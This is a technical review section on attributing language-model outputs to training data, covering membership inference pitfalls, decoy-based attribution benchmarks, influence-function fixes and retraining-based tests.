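### Identifying the model that wrote a text

Some studies use the same kind of classifier to identify which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy. Even among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

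Rewriting can make this kind of identification much less accurate. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) used text about financial risk from seven models, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. A classifier that counted words and word pairs identified the model for 98.7% of the original passages, and for 96.7% after translation into another language and back. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% when a model rewrote them to sound like the risk sections of company filings.

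These drops are much larger than those in Mansour and Heckel's rewriting experiment, but Mansour and Heckel trained a new classifier on each rewritten version, whereas Armstrong's was trained only on the original passages. When Armstrong added rewritten examples to the training set, a classifier that counted short strings of characters was more than 99% accurate on every kind of rewriting. The rewritten passages therefore still contained evidence of their origin, which the first classifier hadn't learned to use. So in a style-only control, the classifier should be trained on the same kind of text as the test contains. Otherwise it may do badly only because the text is unfamiliar, making the attribution method look better than it is.

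A classifier that can decline to answer when it is uncertain may still confidently name the wrong source. Armstrong also tested a classifier with this option. It declined on most of the paraphrased passages, but it gave a single wrong answer on 41% of the restyled ones, and on 86% for the worst-affected model.

Both studies identify the model that produced a text, not the sources it was trained on. The features that identify a model need not come from its pretraining corpus. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy, although the two share the same pretraining.

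Inferring a training source from a similarity between two models is also risky. Mansour and Heckel's small classifier could hardly distinguish GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3 on prompts from OpenHermes, a public dataset. It was wrong 48.7% of the time, and a much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. On prompts from a different dataset, Sun and colleagues separated the same two models with 97.2% accuracy. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. They showed that this could produce the similarity. After they fine-tuned a Qwen model on such answers, a classifier's accuracy at telling it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could also be similar because both trained on similar answers from elsewhere.

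### Lessons from membership inference

Researchers learned the value of a style-only control from mistakes in membership inference, the task of guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Most methods, called attacks, rely on the loss, because training on a text usually lowers the model's loss on it. Testing an attack requires members (texts from the training data) and non-members. Many researchers used old texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members.

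WikiMIA tests whether an attack can tell which texts were in a model's training data. It treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members of that data and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried a classifier that counts words and never queries the model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Checking only the latest date mentioned in each text identified 52.3%.

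Das and colleagues beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets they examined, though by less than a percentage point on three. The researchers who built some of these sets had tried to make members and non-members match. One set contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but its non-members were added to the online library Project Gutenberg later than its members. In the meantime, the library had changed its standard header, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Using such details, a blind classifier caught 55.1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 18.8% for the attack.

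A blind classifier's success means the tests couldn't rule out that the attacks were using dates and headers, but it doesn't prove that they were. Stronger evidence came from random splits, in which chance alone decides which texts go into the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used such splits of the Pile, a public training collection. Both blind classifiers and the published attacks, including five recent ones, did little better than guessing.

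*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible reasons for such poor results. A model that goes through a huge corpus only once may retain little trace of any one text, and members and non-members may overlap too much to distinguish clearly. Removing the overlap afterwards can bring back the original problem. Meeus and colleagues found that blind classifiers again did well on most parts of a version of the Pile test from which another team had aggressively removed overlapping texts.

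Newer tests try to remove the differences between texts that a blind classifier could use. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that developers shuffle training data. It takes a copy of a model saved partway through training, and uses the texts the model has already trained on as members and those still to come as non-members. Blind classifiers had an AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, between 0.49 and 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. None of six published attacks did significantly better than guessing on the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters.

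For *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. Blind classifiers averaged 0.50, while the best of 18 attacks reached 0.68, so some of the signal came from the model. Much of that signal came from purpose-built mathematics problems. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else.

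When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, AUC changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, it rose by 0.29 for an attack based on the plain loss and fell by 0.31 for one that adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses. A mismatch in style can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, so a low score on a mismatched test isn't evidence that a text was absent from the training data.

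*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a text in the training data. Retraining a model many times, randomly choosing which texts to include each time, is like a randomised trial of a drug. Testing a finished model on old and new texts is like comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, when the two groups already differed in age and health. The paper proposes statistical corrections for such differences.

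### Running the method on a model that never saw the source

The style-only control removes the model and tests whether the texts alone are enough to identify the source. A second control keeps the attribution method and the source but replaces the model with one that never trained on the source. If the method credits the source just as strongly, the credit can't be evidence of training. Plain text matching, such as BM25, always fails this control because its scores don't depend on the model.

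Mansour and Heckel ran a version of this control in their work on mixtures. They took text from the model trained on four sources and gave it to a classifier that could choose among seven. The classifier correctly assigned almost none of the text to scientific papers or Stack Exchange, which the model hadn't trained on. But it assigned some to C4, which wasn't among the four sources either. This control is imperfect because the model had trained on Common Crawl, from which C4 is drawn, so it may have seen many of the same pages. A suitable control model must not have trained on the source or on copies of its text.

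Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that attacks often mistake an example the model didn't train on for one it did, if the two are very similar. They argue that attacks can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of them it trained on.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a convincing proof of training requires a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the method would flag a model that had not trained on the text. Outsiders can't measure this rate for a commercial model, because they don't know the training data and can't afford to retrain the model. Testing the same model on other texts doesn't provide the rate either, since the model might behave unusually on this text for reasons unrelated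 to training. For the same reason, a single control model is weak evidence, and several are better.

An older model used for comparison can't have trained on a text published after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text also affects what other people write, and a newer model may learn from their quotations and discussions without training on the text itself. The older model lacks those quotations and discussions too, so a lower score from it may have nothing to do with the text's absence from its training data.

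A publisher who plans ahead doesn't need a control model. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, it compares the model's loss on the real number with its loss on the roughly one billion other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the article or a copy of it, the real number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss, so its chance of ranking among the lowest thousand is about one in a million. Style can't explain such a low rank, because all the candidates are random numbers of the same length. But the result would only show that the model had trained on the article, not that any particular answer came from it.

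## Testing attribution with lookalike documents and paraphrases

Researchers test attribution methods by inventing a fact, training a model on documents that state it, and asking the model about it. If the model answers correctly, it must have learned the fact from those documents, so the researchers know which documents a good method should rank first.

Suppose the invented fact is that the Orvane Clock stopped in 1931, and the training data contains three relevant documents. The first says that the Tessel Clock stopped in 1931. The second is a long article about the Orvane Clock with the date deleted. The third is a diary whose writer complains that the tower at Orvane has been silent since the year after the flood of 1930. Only the diary could have taught the model the answer, but a method that relies on resemblance will rank it last, because the first document has almost the same wording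 as the answer and the second has the same subject.

The first two are lookalike documents, which resemble the answer or its true source but lack the fact. When a test includes both lookalikes and true sources in unfamiliar wording, such as the diary, a method that detects resemblance should rank the documents differently from one that detects provenance.

A lookalike can still affect the model if it is in the training data. The sentence about the Tessel Clock might make the model more likely to say "1931" about any clock, even though the fact didn't come from that sentence. Only retraining without the sentence can show whether it changed the output.

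### Invented functions and one-line decoys

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. For one task, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary as the names of functions and their answers. Each function gives the same answer for every input, so f7 always returns v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven genres, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. Yu and colleagues kept the phrase "the output of" and inputs between 1 and 100 out of these documents and used them only in the questions, such as "The output of f7(67) is", so the model couldn't answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

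They then trained other models with an equal number of decoys added. Each decoy is a single line, such as "The output of g7(41) is v7". It copies the question's format and ends in the right answer, but it describes a different function.

A second task taught rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and any other suitcase goes to the Cedar queue. The questions used new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties. This task had no decoys.

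If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top N. Yu and colleagues tested 50 facts with up to 50 documents each. On the function task without decoys, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. With decoys, TRAK's recall never exceeded 0.01 and EK-FAC's never exceeded 0.18. Ranking documents by hidden-state similarity did even worse, placing the decoys above the true documents almost every time.

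BM25 had perfect recall without decoys and averaged 0.96 with them. Each function's name appears only in its own documents and in questions about it, so BM25 gives it a high weight. The decoys don't contain the name and therefore barely lower its recall. But this high recall isn't evidence of provenance, because BM25 doesn't use the model.

TRAK's decline without decoys has more than one cause. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, its recall at fifty documents per fact was 0.51 instead of 0.07. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model went through each document 200 times when there was one per fact but four times when there were fifty. Redundancy also matters, because a method can reasonably give each of fifty redundant documents a low score, though it should still rank them above documents about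 other functions.

### How the useful tokens lose their weight

A document's gradient score is an average of contributions from its tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens stating the fact often contributed very little.

One reason is the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss for that token, called cross-entropy, is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients are

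$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is 1% of the size of the log-odds gradient for a token at p = 0.99, compared with 80% for an incidental word at p = 0.2. A model that has learned a fact well is confident about the tokens that state it, so the documents that taught the fact may score poorly. This fits Chang and colleagues' explanation of their odd result about the Munich Symphony Orchestra.

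Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the signal further. The true documents were about 240 tokens long and the decoys about 12, so each token counted for about twenty times as much in a decoy's average. This gave the decoys an advantage unrelated to their format. When Yu and colleagues used the log-odds loss and summed the contributions instead of averaging them, the recall of plain gradient products on the decoy task rose from 0.05 to 0.85.

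TRAK was also at a disadvantage because it multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of the document's tokens. The model had learned the decoys less well than the true documents, so this factor was between 0.17 and 0.20 for decoys but below 0.01 for true documents. TRAK's near-zero recall is therefore weak evidence that it was responding to the question's format. Testing that would require decoys that are as long as the true documents and that the model has learned equally well.

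Yu and colleagues proposed using the log-odds loss and averaging only a document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with decoys and fifty documents per fact, plain gradient products had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.30 with the ten-token average alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The table gives average recall before and after the changes.

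| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient products | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK (log-odds only) | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In a sorting-rule example, the changes moved a true document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. The highest-scoring tokens had mostly been names of objects, but after the changes they were mostly the outcomes, such as "Cedar". On the function task, the repaired methods also favoured tokens that gave the answer. Their scores can't depend only on whether the answer is present, since each decoy contains it too. But a true document repeats the answer several times and a decoy gives it once, so repetition may explain part of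 the improvement.

The fix is also harder to apply outside a benchmark, because the best number of tokens to keep differed between tasks, and real cases have no known sources for tuning that number.

### Removing the documents that a method selects

Yu and colleagues also tested the repaired methods by retraining a model on real facts. They used FTRACE-TREX, a dataset from Akyürek and colleagues' fact-tracing study, which has about 1.56 million training examples and labels showing which ones state each fact. They fine-tuned the 300-million-parameter model mT5-small and chose 50 facts that it learned in the process. The dataset had 11,522 examples that stated one of these facts. They had each method select the same number of examples for removal, then retrained the model without them.

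| Examples removed | Share of the labelled examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Chosen by plain gradient products | 8% | 7 points | 3 points |
| Same, repaired | 18% | 23 points | 8 points |
| Chosen by TRAK | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
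| Same, log-odds only | 24% | 40 points | 12 points |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| Same, repaired | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |

The repaired methods found examples that affected the model but missed most of the labelled statements of the facts. Removing every labelled statement lowered accuracy by only 9 points, though this result comes from three retraining runs, compared with eight for the gradient methods. A benchmark that counted only those statements as correct would have ranked BM25 above EK-FAC, even though removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy three times as much.

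The last column suggests how some of the other examples affected the model. Removing EK-FAC's selection also hurt the model on other facts of the same kinds, while results on facts of different kinds changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues say that the top-ranked examples include some from which the model learns the pattern of answers for a kind of fact. For a question about someone's birthplace, such an example might be a sentence about another person's birthplace. It would resemble the answer in form without supporting it, but the answer could still depend on it. A style match like this may be a real cause of the output, even though a reader who followed the attribution would find nothing about the person.

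### Lookalikes that share a subject or a style

CATT's decoys copy the question, but other tests use lookalikes of the true source. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested whether attribution methods could trace unsafe outputs to the unsafe examples. It then added dangerous requests with safe replies, such as refusals, which share the subject and style of the unsafe examples.

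The performance of hidden-state similarity in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. EK-FAC in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, going from 0.83 to 0.82. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to similarities of style, even when the texts differ in intent.

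The labels in this test record whether a reply is unsafe, not how training on it affected the model. Training on refusals may well affect how a model answers dangerous requests, but presumably by making unsafe answers less likely. If so, Jiao and colleagues are right to assume that placing refusals among the main causes of an unsafe answer is an error.

They also tested the opposite case, where the true source shares fewer words with the output. In documents that stated facts, they replaced names with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the documents consistently taught something false. For Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 placed 24% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 58% for gradient similarity. This is consistent with BM25's success in CATT, because CATT leaves a rare shared word in every true source, while this test removes much of the overlap.

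### Invented encyclopedia articles

*DataDignity* combines lookalikes with disguised sources. Three language models wrote its invented articles, and each article has five questions with answers of at most five words. It also has three kinds of altered version:

- A paraphrase keeps the facts but changes the wording and structure.
- A retro-document hides the answers in an article on an unrelated subject, for example by placing answers about biology in the footnotes of an article about architecture.
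- An anti-document keeps most of the wording but removes or changes the facts needed for the answers.

Nine models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on these texts and then answered the questions. They also answered four reworded versions of each question: one set in a role-play, one preceded by irrelevant sentences, one posed indirectly, and one with many key words replaced by unrelated ones.

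Recall@10 is the percentage of answers for which at least one true source appears in a method's top ten. The original article, its paraphrase and its retro-document all count as true sources. The best of eleven existing search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, averaged 37.3. A ranker trained for the task averaged 52.2. The scores were 55.7 and 77.2 on plain questions, but only 12.0 and 17.7 on indirect ones.

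MinHash, which estimates how much two whole texts overlap, was the only word-matching method among the eleven search methods. It scored close to zero, but an answer of a few words could never overlap much with a whole article. BM25 wasn't included, and it might have done much better on plain questions that contained an article's invented name.

The anti-documents are the most direct test of whether a method can distinguish support from resemblance. They remained among the candidates during testing and never counted as correct. However, *DataDignity* doesn't report how often they outranked the true sources. The overall score doesn't show this either, because the ranker could place an anti-document first and the true article second and still get full credit. The paper also includes no ablation in which the ranker is trained without anti-documents.

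Some of the retro-documents may not support the answers either. The instructions for writing them required the meaning of each answer to appear once but prohibited any mention of the question. If the question is what an invented statue is made of and the answer is "copper", the retro-document might mention copper but not the statue. It would count as a true source even though it doesn't state what the statue is made of.

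### What the trained ranker has learned

The ranker is a small neural network that converts features of an answer and a document into two vectors and compares their directions. It is trained to score answers paired with their known sources higher than wrong pairs, including pairs with anti-documents. It trains on 80% of the articles and is tested on the rest, so it can't succeed by memorising which answer belongs to which article and has to learn something general about how answers relate to their sources.

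That general relation could be that the document supports the answer. The ranker's labels identify the document each question was based on, not how the model's answer would change without that document. The models also trained on the altered versions, so either the original or its paraphrase alone could have been enough for them to learn the same fact. *DataDignity* describes a high rank as evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim.

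The comparison of input features supports the same conclusion for plain questions. The ranker did best on these with text features alone, which a separate embedding model computed from the question, answer and document. Like BM25, this version of the ranker does not use the model that produced the answer.

The target model's hidden states were more useful when key words in the question had been replaced, giving more than three times the recall of text features. The hidden states may retain traces of training on the articles, or they may represent meaning better than the embedding model does when the wording is strange. Repeating the test with hidden states from before the model trained on the articles would help separate these explanations, but *DataDignity* doesn't report this control. Without it, the gain over existing search methods shows that the ranker is better at recognising the right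 article, but not that the article caused the answer.

### When the output contains more than the behaviour in question

Sometimes the user wants the source of a trait, such as hostility, rather than of a fact. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that influence scores based on a single output tend to find training examples that match its surface details. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset in which half the examples expressed extreme opinions. When they asked the model about revenge, it recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws.

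Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by theme and found the most influential groups. With standard influence functions, the top themes were generic, including legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. They then replaced the gradient of the loss on the output with the gradient of a measure of how strongly the model's hidden state expresses an "evil" trait. The top themes became slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and criminality.

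This comparison involved only one answer, and the legal examples weren't necessarily a mistake. The usual loss covers every token of the output, so examples about law may have made the legal phrases more likely. They would then correctly explain what produced the text, but they would be a poor explanation of what made the model evil.

Retraining gave stronger evidence. Across four datasets, removing the examples that the new method ranked highest reduced the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. Kowal and colleagues also tried a score that is much faster to compute and measures only how strongly an example's text expresses the trait. It worked well for extreme opinions and bad medical advice, where the harmful examples looked harmful. It sometimes failed completely on school mathematics problems with wrong answers, because training on these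 can also make a model more evil even though their text doesn't sound evil.

### How planted facts differ from pretraining

All of these tests teach the model something in a short final stage of training, which is simpler than pretraining. CATT's main tests use one-token answers and at most 5,000 candidate documents, whereas a pretraining corpus can contain billions. CATT's training also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to 31.5% in a model trained on the function task and to 19.7% in one trained with decoys.

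Invented facts also have few connections to anything else the model has learned. A model can't work out from other functions that f7 returns v7, so it has to learn this from documents that state it. Many real facts, such as the native language of a man from Amsterdam, can be guessed from other things the model has learned. The documents that state a real fact may therefore matter much less than those that state an invented one. For example, when Yu and colleagues removed every labelled statement of 50 real facts, the model still answered most of the questions correctly.

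## Retraining without a suspected document

The direct test of causal provenance is to retrain the model without the document and compare the results. When Yu and colleagues did this with whole sets of examples, the sets with the largest effects were often not the ones that stated the fact. Retraining a large model is too expensive for most people, so anyone judging an attribution will usually see a small version of the test or a cheaper substitute.

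### How to set up the test

A full test has five steps:

1. Choose the output, including the prompt and the exact wording, and decide how to measure it. The usual measure is the loss on that wording.
2. Rank the training documents with the attribution method and remove the highest-ranked ones.
3. Retrain for the same number of steps as before, with several seeds. Removing documents makes one pass through the data shorter, so without matched steps the new model would also have had less training.
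4. Repeat the retraining after removing the same number of random documents, and again after removing documents that merely resemble the output.
5. Report the effect together with the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

Retraining without randomly chosen documents shows how much the output changes regardless of which documents are missing. Retraining without documents that resemble the suspected one shows whether the attribution method has found particular documents or only the right kind of text.

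Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, followed most of this procedure with a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. It isn't a language model, but retraining it many times was practical because it took little compute. They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the average AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003.

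They also compared tasks of the same kind. Some of the artificial tasks contained a misleading shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Removing the top-ranked shortcut tasks lowered performance on a test of shortcuts by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing random shortcut tasks. The influence scores therefore reflected differences among shortcut tasks, not just membership of that class. Ranking by similarity of internal representations failed even the simpler test, because removing its top 10% lowered performance less than removing a random 10%.

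### A passage that a model learned and then lost

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single training example on a language model. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on web text. Each copy trained for 9,536 steps, with 256 rows of text per step. In 24 of the copies, they replaced one row at step 200 with a fixed text that contained a 194-token passage.

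The passage came in three versions: fluent prose about Jimmie Nicol, a real person whose name occurs four times in the training data; similar prose about Gizmo Harrington, whom Speck and Shepard invented; and random keyboard characters. The remaining eight copies kept their original row. Speck and Shepard ran all four conditions with each of eight seeds, and the four copies that shared a seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200.

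To measure learning, they compared models that had trained on the Nicol passage with models that had trained on the Harrington passage in the same position. Fifty steps later, each group had a lower loss than the other on the passage it had trained on, by 0.044 nats for Nicol and 0.039 nats for Harrington. Each difference had the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were −0.009 and 0.010 nats, neither distinguishable from zero.

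A nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. A loss that is lower by 0.039 nats means the model gives each correct token about 4% more probability on average, since e^0.039 is 1.04. Over 194 tokens, these gains multiply and make the whole passage about 1,900 times as likely.

The detection limits determine how much the final result rules out. Speck and Shepard define the limit as the effect that their test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold. With eight seeds, this is about 1.16 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. For the Harrington passage, the limit was 0.025 nats. The early effect was 1.6 times as large, so the test would probably have detected it if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed it if only half had remained. For the Nicol passage, the limit was 0.079 nats, well above the early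 effect of 0.044, so the test might have missed that effect even if none of it had faded.

At the end of training, the largest difference between altered and unaltered copies was 0.052 nats, on a passage the altered copies had never seen. Speck and Shepard attribute it to a drift common to all the altered runs. Without the models trained on the other passage for comparison, they could have mistaken this drift for memory. They added these measurements of the passage after planning the study, so the results are exploratory.

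Individual documents may still matter despite the null result. The passage appeared once, early in training, in one row out of about 2.4 million, and training continued for another 9,335 steps. A document that appears near the end of training, or in many copies, may leave a more lasting trace. The test also covered only one small model and one pair of fluent passages, and it measured the loss on the passage's own wording, not on questions about its content. The result also doesn't rule out a large combined effect from redundant documents.

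### One trained model or the average over seeds

The altered row changed each final model, although the passage had no detectable effect on the average loss. By the end of training, the distance between the weights of an altered copy and its unaltered twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights almost as far as prose. On the last training batch, the losses of an altered copy and its twin differed by about 0.0015 nats, again with little difference between random characters and prose.

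A strict definition of causal provenance runs into a problem if any change in one particular model's output is enough to make the removed document a source. A row of random characters could then count as a source for answers on any subject. Averaging over retraining runs with different random seeds cancels changes whose direction varies from run to run and keeps those that depend consistently on the document.

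Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two questions. Let f be the loss on the chosen output after retraining on altered data, and let f̂ be an attribution method's prediction of it. If f varies with the seed, the expected squared error of the prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f-f)^2\right]=\left(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2+\mathbb{E}\left[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\right].$$

A better method can reduce the error in predicting the average, but no method can predict the variation between seeds from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this variation by fixing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The prediction is then about one specific model, which is usually what matters in a dispute over a deployed chatbot's answer.

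The variation between seeds also affects how to read failed tests. Speck and Shepard cite *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that influence functions don't approximate the result of retraining without a given example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) respond to similar findings in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, under the heading "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". They argue that removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of possible models only very slightly, so comparing a few models will mostly pick up noise.

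Suppose that removing a document raises the average loss on an answer by 0.01, and that the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. If the runs aren't paired, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,600 models trained with the document and 1,600 without it. A poor match between influence scores and one retrained model is therefore weak evidence against the scores, though it doesn't support them either. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments used small networks that predict the strength of concrete or recognise handwritten digits, not language models.

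They also point out that an average can hide an effect. In a small artificial example, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Removing a source document from a language model's training data could have a similar effect. Some retrained models might assign the answer a higher probability and others a lower one, leaving the average loss unchanged.

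Removing a document from the training data and slightly reducing its weight can have different effects. An influence function estimates how fast the loss would change if the document counted slightly less than normal. Suppose a model learns a fact equally well whenever the only document that states it has at least 30% of its normal weight. The influence score is then zero, which is correct for a slight reduction in weight, but a model retrained without the document would not learn the fact.

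### Checking predictions over many removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method on many removals at once. An evaluator picks a number of random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and measures the loss on the chosen output. The method predicts each loss by adding up the effects of the documents left out:

$$\hat L=L_{\text{full}}+\sum_{d\ \text{left out}} a_d,$$

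where a_d is the predicted rise in loss from removing document d. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose four documents, A, B, C and D, have predicted effects of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.05, and the model trained on all four has a loss of 1.00.

| Left out | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
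|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1.35 | 1.30 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 1.25 | 1.10 | 3 | 4 |
| B and C | 1.15 | 1.12 | 4 | 3 |
| C and D | 1.00 | 1.01 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. For n subsets, the score is

$$\text{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum(\text{rank difference})^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8.$$

A high linear datamodeling score (LDS) doesn't show that the predicted effects are the right size, because multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change the score. It also doesn't show that the method ranked the right document first. A method that scored every document in a genre the same could still get an LDS above chance, because some random training subsets would omit more of that genre than others.

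Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scores very high on this test. It calculates the slope for every training example exactly, by working backwards through each step of the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one calculation gives predictions for every possible subset, since each prediction is a sum of slopes. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best existing method scored 0.25.

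These results show that predictions can be good, at least for small changes to fine-tuning data. The scores fall when the removed share rises to 20%, because the slope at full weight predicts large changes poorly. MAGIC also needs a record of the training run and a smooth training process, in which small changes to the weights of examples have steady effects. Ordinary training often isn't smooth. Starting the calculation after a few hundred steps can get around this, but it leaves out the influence of everything the model saw earlier. Analyzing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so the method suits a dispute over one answer from a fine-tuned model better than a search through a pretraining corpus.

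### Documents that state a fact and documents that raise its probability

Chang and colleagues couldn't retrain an 8-billion-parameter model for thousands of questions, so they used a test that needs less compute, which they call a tail-patch. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They did this separately for each of the top ten passages for each of 5,415 factual questions and averaged the results.

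They also checked whether the passages stated the facts. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so it is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. They ran the comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then on the 365 million passages the model had trained on.

| Passages | Mean reciprocal rank | Questions with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
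|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, chosen by BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia, chosen by TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia, labelled as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52 |
| Training data, chosen by BM25 | 0.687 | 85% | 0.83 |
| Training data, chosen by TrackStar | 0.338 | 52% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that make the model more likely to give the answer. TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact did. This is the clearest measured difference between support and causal effect in this literature. BM25's list would therefore be more useful for checking an answer, and TrackStar's for changing it.

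The causal effect here comes from adding a passage, not removing one. If the model already learned a fact from a passage, training on it again may have little effect. A passage may also raise the probability of an answer without having been its source. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of *Présent*, TrackStar's third-ranked passage was a web notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. Training on that notice could make "English" a more likely answer to almost any question about language.

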